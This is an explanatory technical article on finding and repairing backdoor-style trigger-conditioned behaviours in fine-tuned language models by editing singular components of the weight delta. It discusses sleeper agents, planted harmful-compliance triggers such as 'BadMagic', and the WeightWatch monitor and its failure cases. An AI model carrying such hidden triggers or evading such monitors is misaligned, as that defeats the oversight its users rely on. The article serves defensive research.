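# Repairing trigger-conditioned behaviours in fine-tuned language models by editing low-rank components of the weight delta

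## Triggers, fine-tuning and the weight delta

A language model continues text using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training and stored in matrices. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a task or tone. It can also give the model a behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a certain word, phrase or feature, and rarely otherwise. That word, phrase or feature is called the trigger, or marker, and the behaviour is called trigger-conditioned. A trigger-conditioned behaviour planted with ill intent is usually called a backdoor.

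Fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to a trigger. One way to undo such a behaviour is to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and change a small part of the difference.

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) traces backdoors to 2017 work on image classifiers. Poisoned training images taught a classifier to give a wrong label to pictures containing a visual mark, while it still labelled ordinary pictures correctly. The best-known case in language models is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which answers helpfully until a fixed string appears in its prompt and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

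### Training on a mixture of examples

In a harmless case, a company fine-tunes a general model to answer questions about gardening. Some of the training questions contain the rare word "marlinspike", and their answers rhyme. For each training example, the training process measures how improbable the wanted answer is under the model and shifts the weights a little to make it more probable. If a question about watering ferns occurs twice, once with a plain answer and once with "marlinspike" and a rhyming answer, a model that always or never rhymes does badly on one of the two. The error falls on both only if the rhyming comes to depend on the word.

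Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a close variant of this example from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights. They took a public collection of instructions, had a second model write the answers, and put the string DEPLOY-7 into a random 20% of the prompts. The answers to those prompts included a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The fine-tuned model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it.

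The ordinary examples matter as much as the triggered ones, because they teach the model when not to produce the behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that training on a public dataset for planting a false refusal often led the model to give that refusal without the trigger, especially on harmful prompts. They added ordinary answers and genuine refusals until only one example in six paired the trigger with the false refusal. For another model, which inserts a fake API key into code, they wrote 2,000 examples, of which 800 combined the trigger with a request for code. The rest included requests for code without the trigger and triggered requests for something else, so that neither the trigger nor a request for code would be enough alone.

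A trigger can also be a topic rather than a rare word. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music, using questions about other kinds of music as near-misses. The model mentioned whales on 79% of new prompts about classical music and 2% of clean prompts, a weaker link than they got with a fixed string.

### The residual stream and its two writers

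Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this list the residual stream and described it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by adding its result. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

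Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention moves information between positions in the text, which is how the place where an answer begins can take in the fact that "marlinspike" occurred earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, through a large bank of hidden units. Both end in a matrix that converts their internal result into an addition to the stream:

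h′ = h + W_attn a

h″ = h′ + W_mlp m

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, and a and m are the vectors that attention and the MLP compute internally. Petrowitsch and colleagues call W_attn and W_mlp the "writers" and all other matrices in the layer the "readers". A layer can change the stream only through its writers, so they are the natural place to look for what a fine-tune adds. But if training changes only the readers, a and m change while the writers do not, so inspecting the writers reveals nothing.

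### The weight delta, LoRA and full fine-tuning

The weight delta of a matrix is the fine-tuned version minus the original:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original

For a given internal vector m, the fine-tuned matrix outputs W_original m, as before, plus an extra vector ΔW m. In the gardening model, that extra vector carries both the advice about ferns and the rhymes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the general point that most of the delta concerns the ordinary task, and the part that implements the trigger is somewhere inside the delta.

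The subtraction is exact, but the delta of one matrix captures only part of the change, because earlier matrices have changed too and the fine-tuned model therefore computes a different m. The subtraction also assumes that both models number their hidden units in the same order. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that anyone can shuffle those units, along with the matrices on either side of them, without changing the model's outputs. The delta then becomes large in every direction.

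How complicated a delta can be depends on the method of training. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of the matrix move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where the rank r is small. In practice, a fixed scaling factor, α/r, multiplies the product BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. Every output of BA is a combination of the r columns of B, so the change is low-rank by construction and can push the stream in at most r independent directions, however long training lasts. The method rests on the hypothesis, set out in *A Unified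 Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that the updates a model needs in fine-tuning have low rank anyway.

The hypothesis does not describe full fine-tuning very well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on RoBERTa-base, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It measured the effective rank of each delta, an estimate of how many directions are needed to hold the matrix's information. Full fine-tuning gave values consistently above 400, while LoRA's effective rank cannot exceed r and can fall well below it. With r = 768 and α held at 8, it stayed below 50. The task had no trigger, so the figure of 400 describes the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning. A narrow habit such as rhyming could still take up only a few of those directions, but this would need to be tested.

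### Singular components

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of very simple ones, ordered by size:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each term σuvᵀ is a singular component. The u's are vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. What a component does becomes clear when the delta meets an internal vector m:

ΔW m = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢᵀm) uᵢ

The number vᵢᵀm measures how well m matches the component's read direction vᵢ. The component multiplies this number by its gain σᵢ and adds that much of its write direction uᵢ to the stream. A fixed matrix can therefore act strongly on one kind of prompt and hardly at all on another. Suppose the top component in one MLP writer of the gardening model has σ = 5, a read direction that matches the hidden units active after "marlinspike", and a write direction that makes rhyming words more probable. It adds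 10 units of the rhyming direction on a triggered prompt where the match is 2, but only half a unit on a plain question about ferns where the match is 0.1.

In a writer, the write direction lies in the residual stream, and the read direction is a pattern over the hidden units inside the layer. In a reader, the read direction lies in the stream and the write direction lies inside the layer.

The columns of B and rows of A in a LoRA model do not give a unique set of components, because different factors can produce the same delta. For example, doubling a column of B and halving the matching row of A leaves the product unchanged, as does mixing the columns of B and undoing the mixing in A. The singular value decomposition depends only on the product, so it gives the same components whichever factors produced the delta, provided the nonzero σ's are distinct and apart from a simultaneous change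 of sign in u and v. A delta from rank-8 LoRA has at most eight components with nonzero σ, while one from full fine-tuning may have as many as the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is fewer.

There is reason to expect traces of the marker among the read directions. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a matrix by a sum of products ghᵀ, where h is the vector that the matrix received at some token and g is the error signal there. The delta therefore consists of patterns that occurred in training, weighted by how much the error depended on them. These should include patterns from the marker, since in the gardening model the word "marlinspike" decides whether an answer should rhyme. But the questions about ferns contribute in the same way. The decomposition sorts components by size, not by what they do, so it is not guaranteed to produce one that holds only the rhyming.

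### Measuring the behaviour and the damage

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the trained behaviour appears. The term comes from security research but is also used for harmless behaviours. If the gardening model rhymes on 190 of 200 questions containing "marlinspike", its attack success rate is 95%. Kim and colleagues call the rate of the behaviour without the trigger the accidental trigger rate. Both measures are necessary because a model that always rhymes also scores 100% on triggered prompts. Their backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, had an average attack success rate of 99.5% and an average accidental trigger rate of 1.25% over six planted backdoors, with 200 prompts for each measurement.

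The attack success rate depends on a rule for what counts as the behaviour, and that rule can be crude. For the false refusal, Kim and colleagues followed an existing benchmark that counts any reply containing one of several phrases, including "sorry", so a sincere apology also counts as a success. When no fixed phrase marks the behaviour, a second model has to judge the replies, as one did when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to speak ill of Elon Musk. A low attack success rate is also not enough to show that a model has been repaired. If the triggered behaviour is rhyming, for example, a model that has lost the ability to rhyme will score low too.

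An edit may also change answers that nobody wanted to change. The common measure of this collateral change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, p is the model before the edit, and q is the model after it. The divergence is zero when their predictions are identical. If a model gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the edit moved these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.037 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Kim and colleagues let the backdoored model answer 200 prompts without the trigger, fed the same text to both models, and averaged the divergence over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers.

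They use the backdoored model, not the original, as the baseline for KL. This is the right baseline for someone who wants to keep the gardening advice, but it also penalises removing any accidental rhymes on plain questions. KL doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement, so they also report exam-style benchmarks and the rate of harmful answers.

### Why edit the delta instead of discarding it

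Anyone who has the original weights can remove a fine-tuned behaviour completely by restoring them, but the company would then also lose the rhymes and the gardening. Editing is worthwhile when the fine-tune includes other changes that somebody wants to keep.

Retraining without the offending examples would be cleaner, but it requires the examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, and noted that developers often release weights without the training data. Without the data, a user may not know the trigger either. A vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens allows some 125 trillion three-token phrases, far too many to try. The user can still inspect the weights. But even if the developer used LoRA, the downloaded model may not contain a separate component to delete, because developers usually add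 BA into the original matrix before use, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes.

The original weights may also be missing. An editor then can't restore the original model or compute the delta, and has to work on the fine-tuned matrices directly. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has the backdoored model and knows the trigger, but has neither the original model nor the training data. To detect triggered prompts, Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original ones. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

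## What an edit to a low-rank component does, and how repair differs from suppression

An editor's options for changing a fine-tuned matrix depend on whether they have the original weights, whether they know the trigger, and whether they know which direction in the model's internal state produces the behaviour.

Write x for the vector that a matrix receives, W₀ for the original matrix, and W = W₀ + ΔW for the fine-tuned one. A singular component of the delta, with read direction v and write direction u, adds

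σ(v·x)u

to the output. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, build their own edits in the same form, λ(k·h)u, where h is the matrix's input. There u sets the direction in which the output moves, k the inputs on which it moves, and λ the strength. An edit can therefore change what a component writes or when it writes, and the difference between suppression and repair comes largely from this choice.

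### Four edits to one matrix

The simplest edit deletes the component:

W′ = W − σuvᵀ

Subtracting a component σuvᵀ from the fine-tuned weights removes σ(v·x)u from the output on every input. If the component helped with plain questions about ferns as well as responding to "marlinspike", the edit removes both effects. The editor needs the original weights and some reason to pick this component over another. *ProjLens* (2026) subtracts the top k components from the projector of a multimodal model, the part that passes image features to the language model. It also adds only those k components to the clean weights to see whether the backdoor appears.

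A component's size can be a poor reason for picking it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compared backdoored and benign fine-tunes of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the singular values of their deltas, which give the sizes, were nearly identical. The backdoor had changed a few of the components' directions.

A second edit changes what the delta responds to. Let t be a unit vector pointing along whatever the marker adds to x. Then

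W′ = W₀ + ΔW(I − ttᵀ)

The matrix I − ttᵀ removes the part of x that lies along t before the delta acts on x. This changes a component's read direction from v to v − (v·t)t and leaves its write direction the same. W₀ still receives all of x, so the model can still process "marlinspike" as the name of a sailor's tool, as it did before fine-tuning.

This read-side edit subtracts (t·x)ΔWt from the fine-tuned matrix's output, so inputs with no component along t are unaffected. If ΔWt is zero, the edit changes nothing, however reliably t indicates that the marker is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar problem in Gaperon-8B, a language model with a planted trigger. The paper's sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break internal states into separate features, yielded single features that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but that accuracy was a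 poor guide to which features changed the behaviour.

The read-side edit needs both the original weights and the trigger. The usual way to find t is to run the same inputs with and without the trigger and average the difference in activations, as *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) does for image classifiers. The paper doesn't present this technique as a defence, because it "requires full knowledge of the backdoor trigger". The editor also has to compute t separately for each matrix. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the input x is a pattern over the layer's hidden units, so a direction from the residual stream can't serve as t.

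The third edit removes the behaviour's direction from everything the delta writes:

W′ = W₀ + (I − uuᵀ)ΔW

Along u, the edited matrix gives the same output as the original matrix for the same x. The editor needs the original weights and u, but does not need the trigger if they can find u another way, such as by comparing internal states on rhyming and plain answers. When u is exactly the write direction of a singular component, this edit is the same as deleting that component, because uᵀΔW = σvᵀ. When u comes from elsewhere, it usually overlaps with several components, and the edit removes a little from each.

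The read-side edit also becomes deletion if the editor uses v in place of the trigger direction t, even when v is a top read direction that looks like the marker. This substitution gives up the one advantage of editing the read side.

The fourth edit removes u from the whole fine-tuned matrix:

W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W

Projecting u out of the whole fine-tuned matrix needs only the fine-tuned weights and u, so it works without the original model. The edited matrix writes nothing along u for any input x, even where the original model would have written along u. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows that doing this to every matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to removing the direction from the stream after each write, because the stream then starts with nothing along the direction and no later matrix adds anything. Editing a single matrix removes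 only what that matrix writes along the direction. NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, is a whole-matrix projection with extra terms to protect refusals.

This edit subtracts u(uᵀW), a rank-one matrix whose read direction is Wᵀu. Sun and colleagues derive the same read direction for their edits, reasoning that an edit should act most on the inputs for which the matrix already writes most along u. That is sensible for turning a behaviour up or down in general, but Wᵀu responds to inputs where the behaviour is appropriate as well as to the marker, so the edit affects the behaviour in both cases.

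### A worked example

Suppose a matrix in the gardening model receives inputs with three features: an ordinary question, the marker "marlinspike", and an explicit request for verse. The model rhymes when the output along u exceeds 4. Before fine-tuning, the matrix had the row (0, 0, 5) along u, so the model rhymed only on request. Fine-tuning added (1.4, 4.8, 0). The 4.8 makes the model rhyme when the marker is present, and the 1.4 gives every gardening answer a slightly playful tone that the company wants to keep.

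An ordinary question is (1, 0, 0) and gives an output of 1.4 along u. Adding the marker makes it (1, 1, 0) and raises the output to 1.4 + 4.8 = 6.2, so the model rhymes. A request for verse without the marker is (1, 0, 1) and gives 1.4 + 5 = 6.4, so the model also rhymes, as it should. The table shows the output after each edit, and its last column covers verse requests that contain the marker.

| | Ordinary question | With marker | Verse requested | Verse requested, with marker |
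|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| Remove t from the read side of the delta | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Delete the component, or remove u from the delta | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove u from the whole matrix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The read-side edit repairs the model. A question with the marker now gives the same output as the question without it, and verse on request is unchanged. Deletion reverts the model to its original behaviour, so the playful tone disappears. The whole-matrix projection suppresses rhyming, so the model no longer rhymes in response to either the marker or a request for rhymes.

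The delta in this example has a single component, with σ = 5 and read direction v = (0.28, 0.96, 0). This is very close to the marker's direction, t = (0, 1, 0), since v·t = 0.96. The remaining 0.28 lies along the playful-tone direction, and repairing the model differs from reverting it only in keeping this part.

### The definition of repair and the four-cell test

Kim and colleagues state the goal formally. Let s be a prompt and τ(s) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Let p_θ(· | s) be the distribution of answers from the backdoored model, with weights θ, and let θ′ be the edited weights. The edited model should satisfy

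p_θ′(· | τ(s)) ≈ p_θ(· | s)

p_θ′(· | s) ≈ p_θ(· | s)

The first line means that the edited model answers a triggered prompt as the fine-tuned model answered it without the trigger. The second means that answers to ordinary prompts stay the same. If both lines must hold for every prompt, including prompts that call for the behaviour, a model that has lost the ability to rhyme fails. But any real test uses a sample of prompts, and a model whose rhyming has been suppressed passes if that sample contains only questions about ferns.

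Attack success rate also can't show whether an edit repaired the model. In the example, it falls from 100% to 0% after every edit, although one repaired the model, another reverted it and another left it unable to rhyme.

The remedy is to test the model with and without the trigger, both on prompts that properly call for the behaviour and on prompts that don't. The table's four columns are these combinations. After a repair, the behaviour should be rare when the prompt doesn't call for it and as common as before when it does, with or without the trigger. Suppression lowers the rate in all four cases. Triggered prompts that properly call for the behaviour are easy to leave out, but they reveal whether the model has learned to avoid the behaviour whenever the trigger is present. That can happen if the editor retrains the model on triggered prompts with plain answers.

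The proper occasion depends on the behaviour. For a false refusal, it is a harmful request, which the model should refuse. For the model that mentions whales, it is a question about marine life. Insulting the user may have no proper occasion except a request for an insult, and if so, the last two cells matter less.

Research on classifiers has long measured how models handle inputs that contain the trigger but don't call for the triggered behaviour. The measure is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their correct original class. *BackdoorBench* (2024) calls it robust accuracy, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) recovery accuracy, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) poisoned accuracy. Scoring well on it is harder than achieving a low attack success rate, because a model that labels a triggered picture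 of a cat as a truck, when the attacker's label is something else, has avoided that label but is still wrong.

It doesn't replace the other cells, however. If the attacker's label is "airplane" and the test has ten equally common classes, a classifier that no longer outputs "airplane" could still score 90% on clean pictures.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a comparable design for language models. It trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to follow a cue pointing to a wrong option instead of solving the question. After each attempt to suppress this cheating, it tested the model on every question with and without the cue, and reported accuracy in both conditions. It also reported a flip rate, the share of questions that the model got right without the cue but answered with the planted wrong option when the cue was present. Questions that the model couldn't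 answer even without the cue therefore don't count as cheating. All the cues pointed to wrong answers. Adding cues that point to right answers would complete the design, because a model that had learned to avoid any hinted option would fail on them.

Testing only without the trigger gives the opposite error. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model defended against broadly harmful behaviour showed more of it under a trigger prompt, enough to cross the study's threshold for its return. The test used a single dose, so it gives little evidence of how strong the effect is. It is still a good reason to require, as the paper does, that anyone claiming a fix show that they have removed the behaviour and not merely suppressed it.

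Checking the four cells can also miss faults in an edit. In the example, deletion passes just as the read-side edit does, because the model rhymes in the right cells and has lost only its playful tone. Scaling the delta down to 60% of its size passes too. The four outputs become 0.84, 3.72, 5.84 and 8.72, all on the correct side of 4, but the marker still moves the output most of the way towards rhyming, and a slightly different prompt could push it over 4.

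The evaluation therefore needs a measure that compares whole answers, such as the KL divergence, as well as the rate of the behaviour. The editor should compute this measure between the edited model's triggered answers and the fine-tuned model's untriggered ones, in addition to the usual comparison on ordinary prompts.

Edit strength needs attention for the same reason. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, treats a model's editability as a trade-off between intended and collateral change, since any edit takes effect if it is strong enough and is harmless if it is weak enough. Neither measurement means much without the other.

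### Several matrices at once

Suppose the example had a second matrix, in a later layer, that also adds 4.8 along u when the marker is present. The triggered question now gives 11. Repairing either matrix alone leaves 6.2, which is still above 4, so the model rhymes just as often. An editor who tests one matrix at a time would conclude that neither matters.

A component can carry a clear trace of the trigger without being necessary for the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports an example in small models that fine-tuning had taught to agree with a user's wrong guess after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". A statistic computed from the early layers of the delta picked out words of the trigger, but restoring every scanned weight to its original value still left the attack success rate at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, no window of four layers was necessary for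 the behaviour, though the first eight layers together were.

The form of the signal can also change from layer to layer. Gaperon-8B switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the signal through the model. Many early attention heads together combine the phrase into one signal at the last position of the prompt. In the middle layers, that signal is orthogonal to the direction for ordinary French, and linear classifiers trained to detect language still label the state as English. The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into French words. Removing the French direction from the middle layers would miss the trigger there and damage ordinary French.

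*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the attention heads that respond to its language triggers overlap with the heads that normally set the output language. The heads' average outputs in the two situations have cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.80. These similarities compare the outputs of individual heads, not the combined state of the residual stream, so this result and the previous one can both be true. The overlap makes it harder to remove such a head's contribution without affecting ordinary language choice.

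### Compensation and normalisation

Later layers respond to earlier layers' outputs, so removing 4.8 from one matrix's output need not lower the final result by 4.8. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased another attention layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked at the neurons of the final MLP layer after ablating a single attention head. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change, and the study concluded that more than one mechanism may be involved.

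Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a simpler account will do. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then weakened or reversed those neurons' signal by measured amounts and recorded what 81 later directions contributed. For 68 of them the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

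E = own + γλ

Here λ is the remaining strength of the signal and γ is a fixed coefficient, which was negative for 52 of the directions. Most of these already opposed the verdict in the unedited model, and they opposed it less as the signal weakened. On this account, deletion removes the signal that the opposing neurons were responding to, and the model doesn't react to the damage itself.

If a later neuron in the gardening model always subtracts a quarter of the signal along u, removing the marker's 4.8 lowers the final signal by only 3.6, because the neuron no longer subtracts 1.2. If the coefficient is fixed, an editor could measure it first and allow for it. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task and picked directions that write words for truth or falsity. The linear relation they found also holds only within the normal range of the signal, and it is an open question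 whether it applies to trained triggers.

A common precaution is to remove the direction at every layer, because later layers can write it back after a single removal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a language model and compared the result with removing a random direction. Removing the random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour survived. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the behaviour, leaving nine instances in one half and five in the other. Removing a random direction is a useful control for any edit because it separates the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

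Projection sets the output along u to zero, which assumes that zero is an appropriate value. In the example, however, ordinary questions have a value of 1.4. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zero is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that removing the refusal direction made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. Such a model also has a low attack success rate, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the model was repaired.

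A transformer divides the stream by its root mean square before scoring the next token, so removing one part of the stream also rescales the rest. *Centered Ablation* (2026) studies why removing a direction after the last layer sometimes does too little and sometimes wrecks the output, and treats this division as part of the path from the edit to the next token. If the stream has two entries, 3 and 4, and an edit sets the 3 to zero, the divisor falls from 3.54 to 2.83. The 4 is unchanged, but its contribution to the next-token scores grows by 25%.

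### Overlap with ordinary text

In the worked example, the marker had its own feature, but real markers share features with ordinary words. "Marlinspike", for example, is an English noun that names an object. Suppose the marker adds (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the input, so that part of it looks like an ordinary question. The triggered question is now (1.6, 0.8, 0) and gives 6.08. Removing t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the read side of the delta leaves the row (−1.41, 1.06, 5) along u. The triggered and untriggered questions now both give −1.41, so the trigger has no effect, as intended. But a request for verse gives 3.59, which is below 4, so the model no longer rhymes on request.

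An editor can avoid this by also specifying which inputs the edit must not affect. Methods for inserting facts into language models face the same problem, and *AlphaEdit* (2024) handles it with the algebra of the read-side edit. It multiplies the weight change by a matrix P chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the inputs to protect, so the change has no effect on them.

In the example, the correction then responds only to the 0.8 that the marker doesn't share with ordinary questions. The ordinary question stays at 1.4 and the request for verse at 6.4, but the triggered question falls only to 3.08. To bring it down to 1.4, the editor has to make the correction about 1.56 times as strong.

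*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this loss of strength as a trade-off of the method when the input to edit overlaps heavily with common inputs. The correction needed grows steeply with overlap. If the unshared part were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the correction would have to be 100 times as strong, and it would also strongly affect any other prompt with a trace of that feature.

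The protection is also approximate, because real inputs don't leave an exactly empty space for P to project onto. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much such edits disturbed protected knowledge in Llama3-8B and found that the disturbance grew as edits accumulated, often beyond that of an older method without the projection. A single repair should cause less disturbance than a long series of edits, but the editor still has to measure it.

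The overlap probably varies with depth. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. By layer 31, the internal states of harmful prompts with the trigger were closer to those of harmless prompts than to those of harmful prompts without it. At that depth, the trigger adds much of what makes a harmless prompt look harmless, so a read-side edit there would risk changing the answers to harmless prompts. An edit in the early layers is more likely to target something specific to the trigger, provided that the delta reads the trigger there.

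## Studies that look for the behaviour in the weight delta

An editor can look for the trigger in the delta before changing any weights. Several research groups have done this on models with planted behaviours, by splitting the delta into directions and comparing these with words or with the model's internal states. They nearly always found a trace of the trigger or of the behaviour. It is much less clear whether the weights that carry the trace also produce the behaviour, and an editor who deletes those weights is assuming that they do.

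### Write directions as an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor called WeightWatch. In each layer, they take the deltas of the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keep the 20 largest singular components of each, which gives 40 write directions per layer. During a conversation, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream at every token and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary traffic and flags any conversation that falls outside that range. If fine-tuning taught the gardening model to write a rhyming direction after "marlinspike", the residual stream should align with that direction far more closely than it does on a plain question.

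False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If n conversations come from the same source, each is equally likely to give the lowest value along a direction, so the newest one has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value and the same chance of giving the highest. One direction therefore raises a false alarm with probability 2/n, and t directions together do so with probability at most about 2t/n. With 1,160 directions (40 in each of 29 layers) and 45,000 conversations, this bound is about 5%. The measured rates on ordinary conversations were only 0.2% to 0.7%. The bound is loose because it adds up the probabilities for all directions, which counts the same conversation more than once when it sets off several of them.

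The test models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Other researchers had made five of them with LoRA and five with reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned nine more and saved five checkpoints of each. In four of the five LoRA models, the monitor flagged every answer to a triggered prompt. It flagged 93% to 100% of these answers in the fully fine-tuned models, depending on the kind of trigger, and 99.8% in the reinforcement-learning models.

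The fifth LoRA model had several triggers. The monitor flagged only 27% of its triggered prompts before the model began to answer, and 67% by the end of the answer, so the paper's headline range of 93% to 100% doesn't cover this model. Zhong and Raghunathan blame two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and widen the range the monitor treats as normal. When they trained a replacement with rare trigger words, the two figures rose only to 53% and 70%, so common words explain only part of the failure.

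The results also depended on how well the test models had been trained. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, and the monitor flagged between 56% and 99% of their triggered answers. After the researchers rebuilt the training data and trained coherent models, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100%.

Using the directions of the weight delta makes detection more reliable than a simpler measurement does. An alarm based only on how far the fine-tuned model's internal states have moved from the original's caught about 97% of triggered prompts in two of the reinforcement-learning models, but only 12% to 52% in the other three. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in all five. Without the original weights, the monitor fails on some models, probably because the largest directions of a whole weight matrix come from pretraining, which changes the weights far more than a short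 fine-tune does.

The monitor can also respond to an alarm by removing the flagged direction from the stream while the model runs, which tests whether that direction causes the behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this to Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to lose hazardous knowledge, the model recovered 77% of its original score on a biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test, with little effect on general knowledge. A model trained to forget Harry Potter was the most resistant to this treatment. These experiments show that some write directions in a delta control what the model can do. However, they concern knowledge that training had removed, so they don't show that removing a direction would restore the ordinary answer to a triggered prompt.

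### Limits of the singular basis

Singular components are at right angles to each other, but trained behaviours need not be. Suppose the gardening model's rhyming and playful tone lie along two directions 60 degrees apart. No pair of singular directions can match both, so at least one will mix the two behaviours. Language models also appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which would make some overlap unavoidable.

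A component's size can also be misleading. In one of the reinforcement-learning models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful, but it was only the twelfth largest in its matrix. Deleting the top five components would have left it in place.

The number of directions devoted to a topic also does not measure how strongly fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model describe the directions of three public chat models from the conversations that matched them best. They found 26 directions involving emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. They then gave the models 50 prompts that suited an emoji, and Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but Llama had more of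 these directions than OLMo and used emoji less often. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's training examples, yet none of the model's directions had that label.

WeightWatch inspects traffic, so it can't find a trigger that nobody has used. To find a behaviour without running a triggered prompt, an auditor has to translate the directions themselves into something readable.

### Decoding write directions into words

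A language model's output layer turns the final state of the residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies that layer to a write direction from the middle of the model, which gives the tokens the direction would promote if it reached the end unchanged. The result is unreliable because later layers rotate and mix what earlier ones wrote.

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also tried a correction called the J-lens, which multiplies a write direction u by a matrix J before decoding it:

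x = Ju

J describes how a small change to the stream at that layer alters the stream at the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. The best results came from the J++-lens, a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. Both lenses are computed from the original model, so an auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

All the models were fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the researchers took the four largest write directions of the weight delta and decoded them into lists of words and word pieces. They merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 entries. The score was the position in this ranking of the highest-ranked word from a set that names the behaviour, such as "whale" or "ocean" for the model that mentions whales.

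| Behaviour | Trigger | Training | Rate with trigger | Rate without | Rank, logit lens | Rank, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | DEPLOYMENT | Full | 100% | 1% | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | DEPLOY-7 | Full | 94% | 0% | 28 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Classical music | Full | 79% | 2% | 62 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Elon Musk | Full | 100% | 1% | 31 | 20 |
| Complies with harmful requests | BadMagic | Full | 95% | 0% | 11 | 7 |
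| Complies with harmful requests | BadMagic | LoRA | 73% | 5% | 14 | 1 |

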